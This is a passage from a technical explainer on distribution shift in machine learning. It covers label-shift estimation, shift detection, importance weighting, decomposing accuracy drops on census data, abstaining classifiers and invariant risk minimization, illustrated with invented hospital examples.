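$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero if the classifier can't tell two labels apart at all. The number of pixels in an X-ray does not appear in the bound. This is the method's main advantage over earlier ones that compared the inputs directly. In their experiments with images of handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues could not run such a rival on more than about 8,000 examples. The idea of correcting a count of test results is much older, however. They learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a version of the estimator in 1966.

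### Using the model's confidence

The confusion matrix treats a patient with a 51% predicted probability of being sick in the same way as one with a 99% probability. Maximum likelihood, the main alternative, uses the probabilities themselves. It chooses the weights that make the unlabelled target inputs most probable, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sum_y w(y)\,p_S(y \mid x_i)$$

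over all weights that correspond to valid label frequencies.

One way to do this is to start from the source prevalence and average the patients' predicted probabilities to get a new estimate. Each later step corrects the probabilities for the latest estimate and averages them again. For the invented test, the estimates are 10%, 18%, 24%, 27% and 29%, approaching 30%. The first step gives the covariate-shift answer of 18% because it still uses the source's $p(y \mid x)$.

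Both methods give 30% here because a yes-or-no result carries no further information. They differ when the model outputs a range of probabilities, and which is better then depends on whether the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of being sick are sick. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found that maximum likelihood does worse than the confusion matrix with an ordinary neural network, but better once they recalibrate the network on held-out source data.

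Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain why in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. They prove that maximum likelihood converges to the correct weights if the model is calibrated and meets the same invertibility condition that the confusion matrix needs. If the model is not calibrated, the weights may be wrong. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source, and a model is right 84% of the time for each but always reports 95% confidence. If one class grows to 80% of the target, maximum likelihood estimates its share at 73%, however large the sample. A trial run on source data would not reveal this error, because the estimate is correct when the class frequencies have not changed.

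In experiments with simulated label shift, Garg, Wu and colleagues found that maximum likelihood with a recalibrated model had a mean squared error up to ten times lower than the confusion matrix method, and that its advantage grew with the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they gave maximum likelihood only the model's predicted labels instead of its probabilities. The gain therefore comes from the extra detail in the probabilities rather than from the way maximum likelihood fits them.

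### Testing label shift without labels

Under label shift, the target input distribution must be a mixture of the source's class distributions. For the invented test, only a flag rate below 10% or above 90% would rule this out, so the second hospital's 34% is consistent with label shift.

Graded results constrain the mixture more than a single flag does. Suppose the test reports a strong, weak or negative result, and the hospital had been counting strong and weak results as flags. The table gives invented rates for the source, and the results at the second hospital under two of the explanations for the 34%. In the last column, the disease has not spread, and the bad reagent turns some negative results into weak ones.

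| Result | Sick, source | Healthy, source | All patients, if 30% are sick | All patients, if the reagent is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 2% | 19.4% | 7.8% |
| Weak | 30% | 8% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Negative | 10% | 90% | 66.0% | 66.0% |

No prevalence can produce the last column under label shift. The share of strong results would require 10% of patients to be sick, while the share of weak results would require 83%. An estimator will still return a number, and maximum likelihood gives 23% when the true prevalence is 10%. Someone would notice the error only by checking the fit. A prevalence of 23% implies 15.3% strong results, about twice as many as the hospital observed.

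A graded test can still fail to reveal a bad reagent, because the right mixture of strong and weak false alarms would have matched the outbreak column exactly. Lipton and colleagues describe a version of this check for complex inputs such as images, which reweights the source examples with the estimated weights and measures how much they still differ from the target inputs. Under label shift, the difference should be no larger than sampling error.

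Another check compares the overall prevalence estimate with one that combines separate estimates for groups of patients, such as age groups. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, points out that the two should match under label shift. Suppose the test flags 95% of sick people under 60, 80% of older sick people, and 10% of healthy people of any age. At the source, two-thirds of sick people are under 60, so the test flags 90% of all sick people there. If an outbreak in nursing homes makes 30% of the target sick, all of them over 60, the test flags 31% of patients. The overall estimate is then 26%, but estimating by age group gives the correct 30%.

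The mismatch shows that label shift is false and suggests a weaker assumption that may be true, called sparse joint shift. Under this assumption, the age mix of the sick and of the healthy can change, but the distribution of the other findings must stay the same for people of a given age and label. Someone still has to choose the right characteristic to group by, and Tasche describes how to choose it without prior knowledge as an open problem.

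### Detecting a shift without knowing its kind

Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can damage a classifier, so Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for one first. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared such tests on two standard image collections, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, or removing some or all images of one class. They then used each method to compare 10 to 10,000 of the resulting images with unaltered ones, at a 5% significance level.

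Comparing the probabilities that an ordinary label classifier outputs for the two sets worked best overall. It detected 51% of the shifts with 200 images and 79% with 10,000. Comparing raw pixels detected 41% and 72%. Training a separate classifier to tell source from target detected 28% and 67%.

The size and type of the change mattered more than the method. With 200 images, the best method detected moderate rotations, translations and zooming in 70% of runs. It detected a label shift, created by removing images from one class, in only 7% of runs, barely above the test's allowed false-alarm rate. With 10,000 images, it still missed this label shift in 30% of runs.

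Rabanser and colleagues stress that the method works even when label shift does not hold. This makes it useful for raising an alarm, but the alarm doesn't identify the kind of shift. A change in a fixed classifier's outputs proves that the inputs have changed, but it proves that the label frequencies have changed only if one already assumes label shift. At the second hospital, the flag rate rises from 18% to 34% under all three explanations, so a detector would give the same alarm each time. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ that left the inputs unchanged would cause no alarm.

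Detecting a shift doesn't show that it is harmful. The detector flagged the standard division of the digit collection into training and test images because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues judged this shift harmless. In a collection of objects photographed from different angles, training on half of the angles and testing on the other half created an obvious shift but did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

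Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classifier trained to separate source from target can help by picking out the examples that look most typical of the target. A person can then inspect these to see how the inputs have changed. This worked for the slanted sixes, but at the second hospital the classifier would pick out flagged patients whether the cause was an outbreak, mining dust or a bad reagent. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues label the selected examples and measure the model's accuracy on them, so the information about harm comes from the labels.

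### What labels add

Labels for 50 flagged patients would usually be enough to tell the three explanations apart, but they are a poor guide to overall accuracy. Under label shift, the test is right for about 80% of flagged patients. By Rabanser and colleagues' rule, this might look like a harmful drop from the test's 90% accuracy at the source, but the test is still right for 90% of all patients. It was already less accurate on flagged patients at the source, where only half of them were sick.

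A hospital that doesn't want to wait for 50 labels can use the test in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026), which it can check after every label. The hospital first sets a correction, using earlier data or outside knowledge. For each new labelled patient, it divides the probability the corrected model gave the observed label by the probability the original model gave it, and keeps a running product of these ratios.

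For the invented test, the corrected probability that a flagged patient is sick is 79%, compared with 50% originally, so each flagged patient who is sick multiplies the product by 1.59 and each who is healthy multiplies it by 0.41. If the original probabilities are right, the product has an expected value of 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore stop and accept the correction as soon as the product passes 20. If label shift holds and the prevalence is 30%, reaching that point takes around 16 flagged patients.

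The original probabilities would still be right under covariate shift, so a product above 20 is evidence against covariate shift as well as against no change, but it does not establish label shift. Choi cautions that the result supports the correction only relative to the original model, and that a different correction might also have passed. In the invented example, the product will eventually exceed 20 after any change that leaves more than about 66% of flagged patients sick.

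Choi tested the method only in simulations, in which the model predicted a number instead of a yes-or-no label. When the original model was correct, false confirmations occurred in 3.25% of 200-observation runs. The rate was 36% when the original model understated the variance of the outcomes by a factor of two, so a badly calibrated model can make a needless correction look justified.

### When both kinds of shift occur

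The disease may spread while news of the outbreak also brings more people with coughs to the hospital, whether or not they have it. The spread is a label shift, and the change in who comes is a covariate shift. The combination is neither. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* studies an assumption that covers such cases:

$$\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)} = u(x)\,v(y).$$

The shift is a label shift if $u$ is constant and a covariate shift if $v$ is constant. The paper proves that any shift of this form is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

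Factorizable joint shift is more plausible than either of its special cases, but it is too weak to determine the prevalence. Tasche notes that with two classes, any prevalence is consistent with the unlabelled target data. In the source data for the invented test, flagged patients have 81 times the odds of being sick that other patients have. The assumption keeps this ratio the same in the target data and restricts nothing else. If the test flags 34% of target patients, 5% of all patients might be sick, or 50% might be. In the second case, 97% of the flagged patients and 26% of the others would be sick.

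*Factorizable joint shift revisited* narrows the possibilities by requiring the covariate shift to leave the label frequencies unchanged. Its method first uses a generalised version of the maximum-likelihood procedure to find the label shift that comes closest to explaining the target inputs, then attributes the rest to covariate shift. If the first step leaves a gap that more iterations do not close, label shift alone probably can't explain the inputs.

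The second step often closes the gap completely, but this is weak evidence that the answer is right. With the bad reagent and graded results, the procedure would fit the observed results exactly and still estimate that 23% of patients were sick when the true figure was 10%.

### When the symptoms change

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the label shift assumption fails whenever something unrecorded affects both the disease and the findings. The covariate shift assumption fails then too. Smoking, for example, can cause lung disease and also change how healthy lungs look on an X-ray, so a town with more smokers may have both more lung disease and different X-rays among people without it.

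Label shift also fails if the disease itself changes. Suppose a new variant causes milder symptoms, and the invented test flags only 60% of the people who have it, while still flagging 10% of the healthy. The prevalence $\pi$ that produces flags for 34% of patients now satisfies

$$0.6\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.34,$$

so 48% of patients are sick. The estimator would still give 30%, because it uses the 90% rate from the source. The flag rate is well within the range that label shift allows, so it would give no warning.

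Labels from flagged patients would not help much either. About 85% of these patients are sick, so 50 labels would include about 42 sick patients, which is hard to distinguish from the 40 expected under label shift. Choi's test on the same patients would tend to confirm the mistaken correction even faster than it would confirm a correct one. Labels from patients without a flag would be more useful, because 29% of them are sick, compared with the 4.5% expected under label shift. Fifty labels from that group would include about 15 sick patients instead of the expected two.

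## Covariate shift and an income model moved between US states

The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks people about their age, education, occupation, working hours and income. Researchers often use the answers to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose a developer trains one on data from California and wants to use it in another state, where fewer people have degrees and more work on farms. This is covariate shift if people who give the same answers to the other questions are equally likely to earn more than $50,000 in both states. The Californian data are then enough to estimate the model's accuracy in the other state, provided they include every kind of person who lives there. The survey records incomes in the other state too, so researchers can check whether the assumption holds.

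### Reweighting the source data

If covariate shift and overlap hold, multiplying each source loss by the importance weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ turns a source average into a target average. For a loss $\ell$ (for example, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer),

$$E_T[\ell] = E_S[w\,\ell].$$

A developer can also train a new model on the reweighted data, but this can do harm if the covariate shift assumption is false, as an earlier example showed.

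With the two clinics from the first section, the developer could find the weights by counting pensioners. Counting doesn't work for the census data, because most combinations of age, occupation, working hours and so on belong to very few people. The usual solution is to pool the inputs from both places and train a classifier to predict where each one came from. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability it gives that $x$ came from the target, and the pool contains $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

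$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} \cdot \frac{n_S}{n_T}.$$

A pool of 1,000 patients from each clinic contains 800 pensioners from the first and 200 from the second, so a good classifier gives a pensioner a 20% probability of coming from the second. The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, as before. This method needs no labels from the target, but it needs accurate probabilities, especially near 1, where a change from 99% to 99.9% raises the weight from 99 to 999.

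Large weights also make the estimate less precise. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the losses are independent and have the same variance, a weighted average of $n$ of them is as precise as an ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$. At the first clinic, 800 pensioners each have a weight of 0.25 and 200 younger patients each have a weight of 4. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 3,250, so the effective sample size is about 308. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had been younger, those 20 would have 80% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be 31.

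The loss grows quickly with the number of features that differ. Suppose the clinics differ in five unrelated characteristics, each present in 80% of the original patients and 20% of the new ones. The weights for the five multiply, so 10,000 original patients give an effective sample size of only about 28. *MANDOLINE* (Chen et al., 2021) identifies high-dimensional inputs and missing overlap as the two cases where importance weighting struggles.

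### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

Accuracy can fall because the target has more of the inputs on which the model was already less accurate, or because $p(y \mid x)$ has changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a way to divide a drop in accuracy between these causes. The method needs labelled examples from both the source and the target, but the target sample can be too small to train a new model.

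One can compare $p(y \mid x)$ only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which is high only where the source and target distributions both are:

$$c(x) \propto \frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

Let $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ be the model's error rates on input $x$ in the source and the target. The increase in error is then the sum of three changes:

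- $E_C[r_S] - E_S[r_S]$ comes from moving from the source's inputs to the shared ones. It is large if the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source.
- $E_C[r_T] - E_C[r_S]$ keeps the inputs fixed and changes the error rates. This is the part due to Y|X shift.
- $E_T[r_T] - E_C[r_T]$ comes from moving from the shared inputs to the target's. It is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

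To estimate the averages over shared inputs, Cai and colleagues train the same kind of classifier as before. When the source and target samples are the same size, a source example's weight is proportional to the probability that it came from the target, and a target example's weight is proportional to the probability that it came from the source. These probabilities never exceed 1, so the weights, unlike importance weights, cannot become extremely large.

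Suppose the model at the second clinic still errs on 10% of pensioners, but on 15% of younger patients instead of 5%. Its error there is 14%, compared with 9% at the first clinic and the 6% that reweighting predicts. The shared distribution has equal numbers of pensioners and younger people, and on it the error rises from 7.5% to 12.5%. Y|X shift therefore accounts for all five points of the increase. The change in inputs from the first clinic to the shared distribution lowers the error by 1.5 points, and the change from the shared distribution to the second clinic raises it by the same amount.

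The size of this part depends on the mix of patients used for the comparison. The same change in error rates would mean a loss of two points with the first clinic's patients and eight with the second's. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their conclusions changed little. The method also attributes all errors on entirely new inputs to the change in inputs, because the source data contain nothing to compare them with. Even when the part attributed to Y|X shift is zero, $p(y \mid x)$ may have changed, since an increase in error on some inputs can offset a decrease on others.

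Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data with shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, but left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the drop to Y|X shift. When they added education and trained a new model, again only on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

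In another test, they trained a model on data in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented, then used it on the general population. The method correctly attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to the change in inputs, and training on reweighted data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting was impossible, but adding training examples of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The split was useful because it pointed to a different remedy in each case: adding a missing variable, reweighting the data or adding new data.

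They also used it to investigate why a popular method for adapting to new data did not help with satellite images. The method trains a neural network to represent source and target images so that they are hard to tell apart. This reduced the part of the drop due to the inputs, but increased the part due to a changed relationship between the representation and the label. Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows for this, since making the representations more similar reduces $d$ but can increase $\lambda$.

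### The study of 169 source-target pairs

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to natural shifts in five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of US traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues chose a source for each task, such as California, and used the other states, cities or years as targets.

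This gave 169 pairs. For each, they measured how much of the accuracy drop of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, came from Y|X shift. In most pairs, it accounted for more than half of the drop. The paper gives the proportion of such pairs as 80% in the introduction and 87.2% later. It also describes all 169 as having drops of more than 8 percentage points, but 169 seems to be the number of all possible pairs, and at least one natural shift in the table below had a smaller drop.

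| Task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to changed $p(y \mid x)$ | $R^2$ between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
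| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income in California, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the shift in the last row artificially, by drawing 80% of the source from people aged 25 or under and 80% of the target from older people. Among the natural shifts, they found that changes in the inputs were prominent only between years.

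The last column compares 22 learning algorithms, each with 200 settings. Earlier work on images had found that models with higher source accuracy reliably have higher target accuracy. In the census and traffic data, this roughly held when the inputs had changed, but the relationship was much weaker when $p(y \mid x)$ had changed. Accuracy in California is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for Puerto Rico.

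*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which uses a separate collection of tests on tabular data, reports a linear trend between source and target accuracy, and a strong relationship between the accuracy drop and changes in the label frequencies. The first finding disagrees with Liu and colleagues' result, which suggests that the trend depends on which datasets one picks. The second is easier to reconcile with their result, since a change in label frequencies usually changes $p(y \mid x)$ as well.

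That is also a reason not to generalize the 80% figure to all distribution shifts. Liu and colleagues' data cover economics and transport, mostly in the United States, but not medicine. Fifty of the pairs use the same income task with California as the source, so they are far from independent. Liu and colleagues expect Y|X shift to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. They also found little of it in several older tabular benchmarks that compare demographic groups. When they trained models on the largest group, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women, the models did almost as well as the best models for the smallest group.

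None of the 22 algorithms solved the problem. Combinations of decision trees were competitive in six of the seven settings in the table, but their accuracy dropped about as much as that of other methods. Some of the algorithms use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the source. Their ranking varied greatly between settings. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* attributes the lack of consistent gains to the algorithms' unchecked assumptions about the data, and notes that the worst-case distributions these methods prepare for do not match the real targets.

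Wang, Liu and colleagues later expanded their study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023). They again found that Y|X shifts were the most common and that robust algorithms did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model, such as decision trees or a neural network, mattered more than the set of distributions a robust method was designed to handle.

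### Why a missing variable changes $p(y \mid x)$

Suppose income depends on the recorded answers $x$ and on an unrecorded characteristic $u$. The probability that a model can learn from the records is an average over $u$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\,p(u \mid x).$$

Even if $p(y \mid x, u)$ is the same everywhere, $p(y \mid x)$ changes when $u$ becomes more or less common among people with the same record. For example, suppose 70% of managers with a certain record earn more than $50,000 if they speak English fluently, and 30% do if they don't. If 90% of these managers are fluent in the source but only 20% are in the target, the share earning that much falls from 66% to 38%, and so does the accuracy of a model that predicts a high income for all of them. No reweighting of the recorded answers would reveal this, because the managers' records are identical.

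Liu and colleagues looked for a real example in the move from California to Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place's data, weighted towards the shared inputs, and used a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most, which was among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs need communication skills, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the original survey, which reduced the accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1.

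This makes language a plausible cause, but it doesn't prove that $p(y \mid x)$ is stable once $x$ includes English proficiency. A model trained in California learns that people with poor English tend to earn less, so it will predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico whatever the reason for the lower incomes there. Liu and colleagues say only that the missing variable may be one cause, and call the case study a heuristic illustration. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota.

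They also found that adding labelled data from 250 Puerto Ricans in the group where the models disagreed improved accuracy more than adding data from 250 chosen at random. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues do a similar search in two steps, first for a subgroup with an unacceptable loss of performance and then for the variables that explain it.

Recording more variables can make covariate shift more likely to hold, but each additional variable that differs between source and target makes the importance weights more extreme and reduces the effective sample size. It can also break overlap. If every manager in the source spoke fluent English, the source data would contain no information about managers who don't.

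### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Incomes are available for everyone in the survey sample, but in many other settings, earlier decisions determine which labels exist. A hospital knows the result of a blood test only if a doctor ordered it, and a bank knows whether a borrower repaid only if it approved the loan. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend importance weighting to such cases. Let $D$ be 1 if a source patient has a recorded label and 0 otherwise, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that a patient with record $x$ has one. Then

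$$E_T[\ell] = E_S\!\left[w(x)\,\frac{D}{e(x)}\,\ell\right].$$

If doctors at the first clinic test a quarter of younger patients, each tested patient stands for four like them. The importance weight for younger patients is also 4, so the combined weight is 16. The formula relies on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same record, whether a label exists has nothing to do with the outcome.
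- Covariate shift holds.
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of having a recorded label.
- The importance weights have an upper limit.

Because the combined weights can be very large, Ulichney and Coston don't use the formula directly. They train another model to predict the loss for each record and average its predictions over the target's inputs. They then use the weighted source examples to correct for errors in those predictions. Errors in the weights therefore matter only to the extent that the predicted losses are also wrong. If both are off by about 10%, the error in the result is roughly 1%.

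They tested this estimator on records from US intensive-care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. They simulated the outcomes so that they knew the right answers. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for the difference in patients or only for the missing labels could be badly wrong.

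Next, they used synthetic data to break each assumption in turn, by increasing amounts. When some source patients became very unlikely to have a label, the new estimator remained unbiased. When the importance weights became unstable, it was still the least biased of the methods they compared. But every estimator became increasingly biased when an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and whether a label existed, and also when $p(y \mid x)$ changed in the target.

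Unfortunately, the estimator is most robust to the problems that a developer has some chance of noticing. A developer can at least partly check whether every kind of patient has a chance of a label, and can compare the inputs to look for extreme weights. But Ulichney and Coston point out that a developer cannot directly test covariate shift or the assumption about missing labels with the available data. They also applied the estimator to real outcomes from the same hospitals, but they could not measure its errors there, because nobody knows the results of tests that doctors didn't order.

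### A bound in place of an exact assumption

Covariate shift requires that $p(y \mid x)$ not change at all. A weaker assumption is that it changes by no more than some amount one can estimate. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) investigates whether one can estimate that amount from the change in the inputs.

Their data come from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. They analyse 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. To predict the result at one site (the target), they use the results from another (the source) and the characteristics of the target's participants, such as age, gender, education and political views. Each prediction is an interval, so they can count how often it contains the target's actual result.

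Intervals calculated assuming no shift missed the result too often, and so did intervals calculated assuming covariate shift, even though the laboratories had tried to run identical experiments. So reweighting participants by their recorded characteristics was not enough. Jin and colleagues cite a similar finding from experiments with welfare-to-work programmes, in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

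However, the size of the change in the inputs was still a useful guide to the size of the change in the outcomes given the inputs. When Jin and colleagues put both changes on a standardised scale, the change in the outcomes given the inputs was often smaller. Intervals that used the change in the inputs as an upper bound contained the target result as often as they should, and were much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst possible change.

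Jin and colleagues explain this with a model in which many small accidents, such as how each laboratory happened to recruit its participants, alter the population at random. These accidents favour no particular direction, so they disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree. Researchers can therefore use the change they measure in recorded characteristics as a guide to the change in unrecorded ones. Because the random assignment of treatments stays the same at every site, outcomes in this model change less than the recorded characteristics do.

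The explanation also indicates where the bound should fail. Jin and colleagues limit it to settings like these projects, where people try to keep conditions the same and deviate only for practical reasons. They say the random model may not be appropriate if, for example, a study of university students is followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people. Puerto Rico's different main language is also more than a small accident, so nothing in their evidence suggests that the bound would hold for the income model. But unlike exact covariate shift, the assumption has held up when tested on many pairs of real populations, and anyone with labelled data from several earlier sites can repeat that test.

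### Models that can decline to predict

Another approach is to let the model abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled test examples. The test examples can come from anywhere, and an adversary who knows everything about the learner may even choose them. The learner outputs a selective classifier, which labels some inputs and abstains on the rest. The method guarantees a low error rate on the test examples and a low abstention rate on the source.

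Suppose a disease is present exactly when a hormone level lies within some interval. The developer knows this but not where the interval is. The training patients had levels from 0 to 40 and from 60 to 100, and all were healthy, so the obvious classifier labels everyone healthy. But any level that did not occur in training might lie inside a tiny interval of sick patients, so a learner that abstained whenever there was any doubt would abstain on almost everyone.

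Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm instead looks for a rule that fits all the training data but disagrees with the classifier on a substantial fraction $\epsilon$ of the test examples. If many test patients have levels between 40 and 60, "sick between 40 and 60" is such a rule, and the learner abstains wherever the rule and the classifier disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. If the test patients resemble the training patients, any interval that covers many of them would also cover some healthy training patients. Calling that interval sick would contradict the training data, so the learner doesn't abstain.

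The proof is short. The true rule always fits the training data. If the classifier were still wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test examples, the search would have found the true rule and continued. As for abstention, each round removes at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test examples, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. A rule that agrees with the classifier on all $n$ training examples can disagree with it on only about $(d \log n)/n$ of the source, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the candidate rules. The learner therefore abstains on at most about

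$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{d \log n}{n}$$

of the source. Setting $\epsilon = \sqrt{(d \log n)/n}$ makes the limits on errors and abstention equal. For intervals ($d = 2$) and 10,000 training examples, both are about 4%, ignoring constants.

Nothing limits how often the learner abstains on the target. If all the test patients have levels between 40 and 60, it abstains on all of them and makes no errors. This is reasonable, but someone else then has to diagnose the patients.

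Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, then makes a single decision about the whole target. It either refuses the target or outputs a classifier and certifies that the classifier's target error is low. The definition requires the learner to accept with high probability when the input distribution has not changed, which prevents it from always refusing.

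A learner could satisfy this definition by refusing after any change, but with many features, detecting every possible change would take an impractical amount of data and computation. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for some standard cases, such as rules that divide normally distributed inputs with a flat boundary. The algorithms compare simple statistics of the source and target inputs and estimate how many target inputs lie where well-fitting rules disagree. Early versions could refuse after a tiny shift. In 2024, Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan published algorithms that tolerate moderate shifts, and efficient algorithms that abstain on individual inputs.

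These are probably the closest existing results to a general guarantee. Importance weighting fails without overlap, whereas these learners allow the inputs to change in any way and make no prediction when the source data are not informative enough. But they assume more about the labels. In the basic version of both results, one rule from a known class must label every source and target input correctly. Klivans and colleagues also treat cases in which no rule is perfect, but the certified error then depends on $\lambda$, as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

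In Ben-David and colleagues' example with odd and even points on a line, no threshold labels both sets correctly. Every threshold that fits the odd points also labels almost all the even points 0, so a learner that assumed some threshold was right about both would have no reason to abstain and would be wrong on almost the whole target.

The income model does not meet the basic assumption either, since XGBoost misclassifies about 19% of people even in California, and people with identical answers can have different incomes. A learner might refuse the target because Puerto Ricans give a different mix of answers from Californians. But if the mix were the same, the definition would require the learner to accept the target with high probability, even if people with the same answers earned less in Puerto Rico.

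## Methods for unseen domains that assume some relations stay stable

Sometimes a developer has no data from the target domain, not even unlabelled inputs. For example, a company that sells diagnostic software can't collect X-rays from hospitals that aren't customers yet. But it may have labelled data from several environments, such as the hospitals where it developed the software. Domain generalization is the problem of learning from several environments to predict in a new one.

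Importance weighting can't help here, because the weights depend on the target's inputs. Methods for this problem instead assume that some features of the input have the same relation to the label in every environment, including those nobody has seen. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for these features, the assumption is that

$$p_e(y \mid \Phi(x)) = p_{e'}(y \mid \Phi(x)) \quad \text{for all environments } e \text{ and } e'.$$

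This is covariate shift for a chosen set of features. Everything else about the input may change, as in Aaronson and colleagues' sparsity theorem. Adding English proficiency to the income model's records seemed to make $p(y \mid x)$ more stable, whereas the methods in this section mostly try to do so by leaving information out.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on cows on a beach. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures of cows from one country and 90% from another, the difference is a hint that grass is not what makes something a cow, and shuffling the two collections together would lose that hint.

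The usual reason to expect a stable relation is that the features cause the label. In another of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples, $X_1$ causes $Y$, which causes $X_2$. One can think of exposure to a toxin, the severity of the resulting illness, and a laboratory measurement of that severity:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

The first noise term and $X_1$ both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the second noise term always has variance 1. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives the same rule in both environments, $Y = X_1$. The best rule using both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Its mean squared error in the first environment is about 0.9, compared with 10 for $X_1$ alone. But if a new laboratory reports $X_2$ on a different scale, the rule using both variables fails, while $Y =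 X_1$ still works.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method, invariant risk minimization, on images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a random 25% of the labels, and then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but for only 10% in the test environment. The shape of the digit predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour is therefore more accurate than shape in training, but a model that learned to rely on it would be wrong on 90% of the test images.

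The method looks for features $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that uses them, such that $w$ is the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Colour fails this condition, because the best classifier for it is 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other. Shape passes, since 75% is right in both.

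This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that scales its output. The derivative is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment. A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence, colour's average accuracy across the two environments, is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, so it is penalised in both.

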